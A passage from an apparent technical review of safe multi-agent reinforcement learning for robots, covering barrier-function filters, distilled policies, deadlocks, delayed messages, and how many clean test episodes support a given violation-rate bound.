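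### Learned corrections and learned skills

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, use separate networks for the task and for safety. They first train a MAPPO policy for the task and freeze it. A second network then learns to add a correction to each action by imitating the solutions of a barrier program, so the agents don't have to solve the program at run time.

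The paper's abstract reports zero violations, but its results table gives a rate of 3.3%:

| Method | Violation rate | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| Deng and colleagues | 3.3% | 82.9% |
| MACPO | 2.3% | 72.7% |

This is a good compromise between safety and task performance, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because a network that imitates a program will sometimes get the answer wrong and nothing checks its output. The paper defines the violation rate as one minus the share of targets reached, which doesn't fit these figures, so it is unclear what counts as a violation.

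HMARL-CBF (Ahmad, Sabouni et al., 2025), a method developed for traffic, keeps the barrier program at run time. For each vehicle, a high-level policy chooses a *skill* that lasts several steps. The vehicle carries out the skill by solving a quadratic program with barrier constraints at every step. The agents learn which skills to choose and which settings to use in the program, such as how quickly the vehicle may approach the edge of its safe region.

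The table gives the share of vehicles that reached their destination in five simulated traffic scenes. The last two columns are for two altered versions of HMARL-CBF, one that chooses skills at random and one that ignores each road-edge constraint half of the time.

| Scene | Vehicles | Best method without barriers | HMARL-CBF | Random skills | Half of the road-edge constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
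| Merge | 15 | 48% | 99% | 94% | 91% |
| Intersection | 30 | 73% | 97% | 86% | 80% |
| Roundabout | 30 | 85% | 99% | 68% | 60% |
| Bottleneck | 25 | 75% | 99% | 65% | 55% |
| Tollgate | 40 | 11% | 99% | 91% | 92% |

The results with random skills suggest that barriers account for most of the success at the merge and the tollgate, while learned coordination matters more at the roundabout and the bottleneck. Ahmad and colleagues prove that the vehicles stay safe if they meet the barrier constraints at every step, but 3% to 7% of vehicles failed at the intersection, depending on the version of the method. The proof doesn't show that the program always has a solution, and the experiments used an approximate model of the vehicles.

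### Can the team do without its filter?

A policy that doesn't take its filter into account may keep proposing unsafe actions. The simplest remedy is to use the same filter during training and afterwards. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained this way converges to the best safe policy if the filter prevents all violations and is no more restrictive than necessary. The proof assumes that the rules of the environment stay fixed, so it doesn't directly cover several agents learning at the same time.

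Removing the filter after training is dangerous. In the aisle, the filter reduces a proposed advance of 0.4 m per robot to 0.25 m. Proposing 0.4 m therefore earns the same reward as proposing 0.25 m, and the robots have no reason to prefer the safe proposal. If the designers later remove the filter and both robots advance 0.4 m, the gap shrinks to 0.2 m. Gadipudi and colleagues used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, to train agents with a filter, and found that the agents collided in 98% of episodes when run without the filter.

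Their own method trains a policy that can work without a filter. The agents learn the task through implicit Q-learning, using only the corrected actions they carried out. But the filter keeps them away from near-collisions, so they don't learn from experience what to do in one. The second part of the method, called *distillation*, therefore generates artificial near-collision states, gets a safe action for each from the filter, and trains the policy to imitate those actions.

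For robots that control their speed directly, Gadipudi and colleagues prove a limit on how much harm imitation errors can do. Suppose the policy never breaks the barrier condition by more than e, so that

dh/dt ≥ −αh − e.

If h ever fell to −e/α, the right-hand side would be zero and h could fall no further. Small errors therefore don't add up over time. With α = 2 per second and an extra margin of 5 cm, the robots stay apart as long as e is below 0.1 m/s. This guarantee is harder to extend to robots that control their acceleration, because the effect of taking finite steps can use up most of the margin, so the evidence for them is experimental.

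The distilled policies used only local observations and had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. A third of these episodes had only one agent, so the evidence about teams comes from the 1,200 with three agents. If those 1,200 episodes were independent, they would rule out a collision rate above about 0.25% with 95% confidence.

The next table shows what each part of the method contributes. The researchers trained all versions with three agents and four obstacles, and also tested them with 16 agents and two obstacles.

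| Training method | Collisions, 3 agents | Goals reached, 3 agents | Collisions, 16 agents | Goals reached, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7% | 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2% | 92.6% |
| Implicit Q-learning only | 8% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Soft actor-critic and distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13% | 99.6% |
| Soft actor-critic only | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

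Distillation prevents most of the collisions. Adding task learning to distillation helps larger teams reach their goals but makes them less safe. Policies trained with three agents had no collisions in teams of up to eight. With twenty agents and random starts and goals, there were collisions in 3.3% of episodes.

In tests with three agents and four obstacles, agents that could see everything collided in 7% to 8% of episodes, while agents with local sensing never collided. Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is safer, but the two types of agent also used different kinds of neural network, which may explain the difference.

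The policies also worked on small drones. In 17 of 18 flights, each with three or five drones, every drone reached its goal without contact. A motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions, so these flights didn't test onboard sensors.

Another approach penalises agents for relying on the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues tested a method of this kind, CBF-RL, which worked well for single agents. But with three agents and four obstacles, its agents reached almost no goals, because every route passed close to another agent or an obstacle and incurred a penalty. Xu and colleagues also use their barrier as a reward early in training, but keep the filter afterwards.

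Designers should keep the filter if the robots have enough communication capacity and computing power to run it. Distillation is still useful then, because a policy that proposes safe actions needs fewer corrections and is less dangerous if the filter fails.

### Robots that stop and never restart

After the robots in the aisle have each advanced 0.25 m, they are 0.5 m apart. Both propose to advance another 0.4 m, but the nearest permitted joint action is for neither to move. The same thing happens at every later step. This is a *deadlock*, and a log of collisions and minimum distances would not reveal it.

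Filters are prone to deadlock because they minimise the change to the current action, regardless of whether the team will ever finish its task. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can cause deadlocks in narrow passages. Kushwaha and Biron list deadlock and optimisation programs with no solution as the main open problems for filters with hard barrier constraints.

Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, address the problem for robots whose paths cross. They define a deadlock as a state in which every robot has stopped, the controller tells none of them to move, and none has cleared the crossing. To prevent it, their program includes an extra cost that makes one robot more willing to yield. For two robots with accelerations u₁ and u₂, the extra cost is

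(q₁₂ + q₂₁)u₁u₂ + B(q₂₁ − q₁₂)(u₁ − u₂),

where B is the hardest possible braking and the designers choose q₁₂ and q₂₁. If q₂₁ is larger, the cost is lower when robot 1 accelerates less than robot 2, so robot 1 tends to give way. This affects the robots before they get close enough for the safety constraint to matter. Simply giving one robot's proposal more weight wouldn't do so, because the program leaves both proposals unchanged until they conflict.

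Rostomyan and colleagues prove that suitable choices of these numbers and of the robots' usual controller prevent deadlock. They also use slack to keep the program solvable. Because braking is limited, penalizing slack more heavily can't eliminate it, so they enlarge the safety margin to compensate. The method requires a central controller and identical robots that travel along straight, fixed corridors.

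A preference for yielding doesn't help two robots that are already face to face in a narrow aisle, because one of them has to back out. *A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (2025) notes that methods that only change robots' speeds along fixed paths can't guarantee that every robot in a large team will reach its destination. Designers therefore need a route planner or a rule that lets robots enter from only one end at a time. A limit on waiting time, such as the two-minute limit at the crossing, at least makes a deadlock count as a violation.

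### Wrong models and late messages

A filter's calculations are only as accurate as its model. Suppose the model sets a robot's braking at 1 m/s², but on a wet floor the robot brakes at only 0.5 m/s². From 2 m/s, it needs 4 m to stop instead of 2 m, so it can overshoot by 2 m even if it follows every command. Designers can use the worst braking they expect instead of the average, but the robots will then have to slow down earlier on dry floors too.

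The bound on imitation errors also applies to small errors in speed. If wheel slip can make two robots approach each other up to 0.1 m/s faster than the filter intended, and α is 2 per second, an extra margin of 5 cm is enough.

Message delay can also make the filter overestimate the gap between robots. If two robots are approaching each other at 1 m/s each and their position messages are 0.2 s old, the real gap is 0.4 m smaller than the filter's figure. A filter that allows a gap of 0.5 m could therefore let them get within 0.1 m of each other. To prevent this, the filter should subtract the most that the gap could have shrunk since the last message. If messages stop arriving, this amount keeps growing, so the filter slows the robots and eventually stops them.

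## Testing whether the trained team is safe

A safety proof for a filter holds only for the model the filter uses, and most trained policies have no such proof. Designers therefore have to test the team they intend to release, with learning switched off and any shield or filter it will use in place. They can run many episodes and count the violations, but the result depends heavily on how they count and which situations the episodes contain.

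### Success and safety in the same episode

Many papers report how often a team completes its task and, separately, how often it stays within its constraints. These two figures don't show how often the team does both in the same episode. Suppose two warehouse teams run 100 episodes each. The first finishes its orders safely in 60 episodes and neither finishes them nor stays safe in the other 40. The second hurries in 40 episodes, finishing its orders but causing a double entry, stays safely parked without finishing its orders in another 40, and finishes its orders safely in only 20. Both teams have a 60% completion rate and a 60% safety rate.

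| Team | Task completed | No violation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warehouse team | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Second warehouse team | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, pushing a package past one obstacle | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |

The last row is a real case from *SafeDiSTL*. If deliveries and violations had been independent, about 11% of episodes would have been both successful and safe. The actual figure was lower because the package touched the obstacle in almost four out of five deliveries. Only the safe-success rate, in the last column, shows this overlap.

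Counting agents instead of episodes causes a similar problem. Guo and colleagues define their safety rate as the share of agents that stay safe for a whole run. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* uses the same measure and reports that 99.5% of agents stayed safe in a team of 512, which means that about 2.6 agents per run broke a constraint on average. A reader can't tell from this rate whether every run had a few violations or nearly all runs were clean and a few had many.

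Per-agent success rates can also obscure how often the whole team succeeds. In the hardest test that Gadipudi and colleagues ran with teams of three, 93.4% of agents with local sensing reached their goals, and none collided. The share of episodes in which all three arrived could be anything from 80% to 93%, depending on how often agents failed in the same episode.

### Violations that a final average hides

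If the agents learn on real equipment, every violation during training matters, and a test of the finished policy won't show them. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, two agents controlling a simulated ant had an average cost of zero after 100,000 steps. The cost then rose as the ant learned to run faster, and it exceeded the limit between 700,000 and 900,000 steps. It later fell back below the limit, so checking only at the beginning and end of training would have missed the violations.

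The same experiments show why a cost curve should be read alongside a reward curve. After a million steps, the comparison methods had costs near zero because their agents had not yet learned to move fast enough to break the speed limit.

Designers should also record the worst moment of each episode, because a count of collisions doesn't show how severe they were.

If the team has a filter, the designers need to know how often it intervenes. *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (Smith, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports that a barrier-function filter for cars had an average intervention rate of 18.7% when the cars couldn't communicate and 11.4% when they could. Fewer interventions usually mean that the policy proposes safer actions. But a filter that overlooks hazards also intervenes rarely, so the rate is only meaningful alongside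 the number of violations. Running the team in a simulator with the filter off shows how much the policy relies on it.

### How many clean episodes are enough

A test without violations doesn't show that the violation rate is zero. If each episode independently has a probability p of a violation, the probability of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

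(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 500 clean episodes, the bound is about 0.6%. The team could still cause up to 60 violations in every 10,000 episodes.

| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound | Violations in 10,000 episodes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 4,800 | 0.06% | 6 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 |

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests its driving policies over ten episodes at each evaluation, as in the first row. That is enough to follow the progress of training, but a policy that crashes in a quarter of episodes could still complete ten without a crash.

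The fourth row applies to the warehouse operator who could tolerate double entries in about 0.06% of one-hour episodes. At 8,000 hours a year, the test would take about seven months in a real warehouse. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 episodes without a violation, or more than 37 years. A single violation would raise the requirement to about 474,000 episodes. Tests of this size are possible only in a simulator, and the resulting bound applies to the simulator, not the real warehouse.

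Repeated testing weakens the bound too. A team that violates the specification in 0.6% of episodes passes a 500-episode test one time in twenty. If the designers retrain it 20 times without making it safer, there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes. They should fix the number of episodes in advance, count failed attempts, and set aside some test situations that they never use to improve the team.

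A safety claim can concern one trained policy or the method that produced it. Researchers usually train a method several times from different random starting points, called seeds, because the results vary. In SafeDiSTL's two-obstacle task, for instance, the safe-success rate averaged 16% with a standard deviation of 11 points over six seeds. If three seeds all produce safe policies, the same formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the share of training runs that produce unsafe ones. Researchers would need 59 safe policies in a row to show that this share is below 5%.

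A company that releases one policy can concentrate its tests on that policy, but it has to repeat them whenever it retrains.

### Searching for failures

Most of the time in ordinary episodes, nothing can go wrong. Suppose a double entry is possible only when two robots reach the crossing within a second of each other, which happens in 1 episode out of 1,000. The designers can start every test from such an arrival. If 300 of these tests are clean, the probability of a violation per encounter is at most about 1%. The probability per ordinary episode is then at most 1% × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, a bound that would otherwise take 300,000 clean ordinary episodes to establish.

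The saving holds only if the figure of 1 in 1,000 is right, a double entry cannot occur in any other way, and the staged arrivals resemble real ones in speed, load and timing.

When a violation has several stages, the designers can estimate its rate with *multilevel splitting*, in which they save the simulator's state at each near miss and run it forward many times. Suppose 1 episode in 50 brings two robots within 1 m of each other, 1 in 50 of the runs continued from there brings them within 0.5 m, and 1 in 40 of the runs continued from that point ends in a collision. The collision rate is then 1 in 100,000, and a few thousand runs per stage are enough for a rough estimate. The simulator or the policies must have some randomness, since otherwise every continuation from a saved state would be the same.

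Near misses can also support a mathematical bound. Gadipudi and colleagues measure how far a policy breaks the barrier condition in each sampled state. They prove that, for any one pair of robots, the probability of a collision at a given step is at most

C × (mean squared violation) / (αρ)²,

where ρ is the extra safety margin, α is the constant in the barrier condition, and C is the most by which the released team could visit any kind of state more often than the sample does. Take α = 2 per second, a margin of 5 cm, C = 10 and a typical violation of 0.001 m/s. The bound is 0.1% per step, or 10% over 100 steps. It held for all 75 policies that they checked, but it is too loose to prove that collisions are very rare, and it covers only robots that control their speed directly.

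An optimiser can also search for failures by varying the starting positions, arrival times and floor friction to make the robustness of the specification as low as possible. A run with negative robustness proves that the team can fail and shows how. How often such runs appear in the search doesn't measure how often the team will fail in use, because the optimiser favours conditions that lower robustness. Finding no failures is encouraging but doesn't establish an upper bound on the probability of failure.

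### How many benchmark hazards are joint?

Even a perfect benchmark score is weak evidence that a team avoids joint hazards if the benchmark contains none. One way to check is to ask whether each hazard would still exist with only one robot present. If all of them would, the benchmark doesn't test for joint hazards.

Gu and colleagues built two test suites, Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite. In the MuJoCo suite, an ant incurs a cost of 1 at each step when its torso is within 1.8 m of a wall or when it topples over. A cheetah incurs the same cost when it is within 9 m of a moving obstacle. In two of the three Robosuite tasks, a robot arm must keep its gripper at least 2 cm above the table. Only the third task, in which one arm holds a peg and the other a hole, has a cost that depends on the position of one arm relative to the other.

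This has changed little in newer suites. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) expands an earlier single-agent suite and also divides single robots among several agents. It lists six types of constraint: speed limits, pillars, danger zones, boundary walls, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. *CRAX* (2026), a faster suite, has five, covering obstacles, speed, height, forbidden contact with the ground and leaving the permitted area.

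| Suite | Hazards examined | Hazards that need more than one robot |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo | 4 robot types | 0 |
| Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite | 3 tasks | 1 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 6 constraint types | 0 |
| *CRAX* | 5 constraint types | 0 |
| *SafeDiSTL* | 3 tasks | 3 |

The zeros slightly understate what the first suite tests. When two agents each control half of an ant's legs, whether it topples depends on both, so the hazard is joint in the strict sense, and these tasks test whether agents can coordinate their movements. But a single controller would face the same hazard, and the agents can't encounter unfamiliar agents, compete for right of way or block each other's path.

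Most tests of those problems come from individual papers. In SafeDiSTL's navigation task, the four robots must form a connected network with no link longer than 3.325 m, which no robot can ensure alone. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) uses rover and particle tasks, where the agents must avoid collisions, and two speed-limit tasks in which each agent controls part of a single body. In *Dual-Quadruped Collaborative Transportation in Narrow Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two simulated four-legged robots moving a load must rearrange themselves to pass through a gate 1.5 m wide.

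A designer who relies on a standard suite should therefore add a separate test for each joint hazard on the project's own list. For the warehouse, that means staging simultaneous arrivals and the awkward cases used earlier to check the specification, such as robots swapping cells.

### Changing the team and its surroundings

The bound from a clean test applies only to conditions like those in the test. Designers often want to train a small team and release a larger one, partly because training is expensive. The epigraph-form method, for example, ran out of graphics memory beyond 16 agents. Its test with 512 agents used a policy trained with eight, and it enlarged the area so that the agents were no more crowded than before:

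| Agents in the test | Agents that stayed safe | Unsafe agents per run, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.8% | 0.06 |
| 128 | 99.6% | 0.5 |
| 512 | 99.5% | 2.6 |

The risk to each agent hardly changed, but the number of violations grew with the team. Gadipudi and colleagues tested their larger teams under harder conditions, with up to 20 agents in an arena 10 m square. In one layout, starting points and goals were random. In the other, the agents started on a circle and all had to cross its centre. With 16 agents, fewer than 1% of the random episodes included a collision, while the 7% rate in their comparison of training methods appears to come from the circle layout. Reports of tests with larger teams should therefore state how crowded the agents were as well as how many there were.

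A separate test should pair the robots with partners they didn't train with. If the designers train five pairs of robots separately, they can also run the 20 mixed pairs in which robot A comes from one training run and robot B from another. This would reveal conflicting conventions like those of the two fleets at the junction. If the robots will meet people or other companies' machines, the test should include partners that brake late or ignore the right of way. In the related field of language-model agents, Li and colleagues found that 40 safety benchmarks left robustness almost entirely untested.

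Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) found in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that faulty observations in a few agents can raise a team's safety cost while its reward stays normal. A monitor that tracks only the reward could therefore miss these sensor faults.

Lost or late messages have affected some systems much more than others. Agents trained with the epigraph form are supposed to agree on a shared target, but in six tasks they were about as safe when they didn't exchange it. The simulated cars that Smith and colleagues tested were more sensitive. With messages two steps late, cars trained for delays had 2 collisions in 50 test episodes with the filter and 42 without it. Cars trained on delays of varying length had none, but a difference of 2 collisions could easily be due to chance.

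How often the policy updates its commands matters too. Abdalwhab, Beltrame and St-Onge (2026) studied how sensitive their robots were to this rate in *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory*. A robot moving at 2 m/s travels 20 cm between commands if it gets ten a second, and 1 m if it gets two.

Designers can worsen physical conditions such as friction, load and wind one at a time until the safe-success rate drops, as RL-STPA did with wind. They can set the operating limit below that point. They should then test combinations, because a robot might have enough room to cope with a wet floor or a late message but not both.

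### Trials on physical robots

Several groups tested trained teams on real machines in 2025 and 2026. Smith and colleagues ran one-tenth-scale cars on a three-lane track and a two-lane oval. The cars used laser scanners and cameras to sense their surroundings, and they exchanged messages over Wi-Fi. The table gives the number of collisions on each track.

| Version | No obstacles | One obstacle | Two obstacles |
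|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, trained with delays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter, trained without delays | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Filter, no communication | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No filter, trained with delays | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with random sensor noise | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Two of the versions with a filter still collided. To avoid collisions, the cars needed both the filter and training with realistic delays. The paper describes the cars without a filter as sometimes faster, but in its results they were slower on both tracks than the cars trained with variable delays.

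It is hard to estimate a level of safety from these results. The paper's table gives collision counts without the number of runs, so readers can't calculate a collision rate. The counts are also the same on both tracks for every version and number of obstacles, which would be surprising if the trials were independent. Messages on the test track took 10 to 20 ms, while Smith and colleagues expect 50 to 200 ms on real roads.

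Gadipudi and colleagues recorded one failure in 18 drone flights, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 24% on the failure rate. In the successful flights, the drones' centres stayed at least 18 cm apart; their propellers touch when the centres are 13 cm apart. Only two of those flights had five drones.

The other trials are useful mainly as demonstrations. *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (2026) used four small wheeled robots in an indoor arena. Its standard was suitably strict, counting a trial as a failure if any robot collided or didn't reach its target in time. Abdalwhab and colleagues had mobile robots serve several machines in a factory-like setting but disabled the robots' arms, so the trial didn't test whether a moving arm could hit another robot or a person. In *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation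 Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025), robots kept formation around obstacles in a 5 m by 5 m arena, with a motion-capture system supplying their positions. The paper illustrates those runs with snapshots of critical moments.

These trials show that policies trained in simulation can work on physical machines, but they included too few runs to show that failures are rare. None of them involved a power grid or a full-sized vehicle in traffic.

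### Matching claims to evidence

Before accepting a claim about a trained team, a designer or a regulator can check it against this list.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The team does its task safely | The share of episodes in which the whole team finishes without a violation, with the number of episodes |
| Violations are rarer than p per episode | About 3/p clean episodes with the final policy, in a test whose length the designers fixed in advance |
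| Any violations are mild | The worst force, speed or overlap in each episode |
| Learning is safe | Every violation from the first training step, and the highest cost reached |
| The training method is reliable | The result of every training run, including the bad ones |
| The policy is safe without its filter | Simulated episodes with the filter off, and the intervention rate with it on |
| The team avoids joint hazards | Staged encounters for each hazard that involves two or more agents |
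| The team can grow | Tests at the final size and crowding, with violations counted for the whole team |
| The agents can work with strangers | Mixed teams from separate training runs, and partners that break the rules |
| The team tolerates faults | Safety costs, separate from reward, for each fault at a stated severity |
| The team works on real machines | The number of runs, every failure, the closest approach, and any outside help such as motion capture |
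| The specification covers the real hazards | Contact sensors, incident reports and reviewers that don't depend on the specification |
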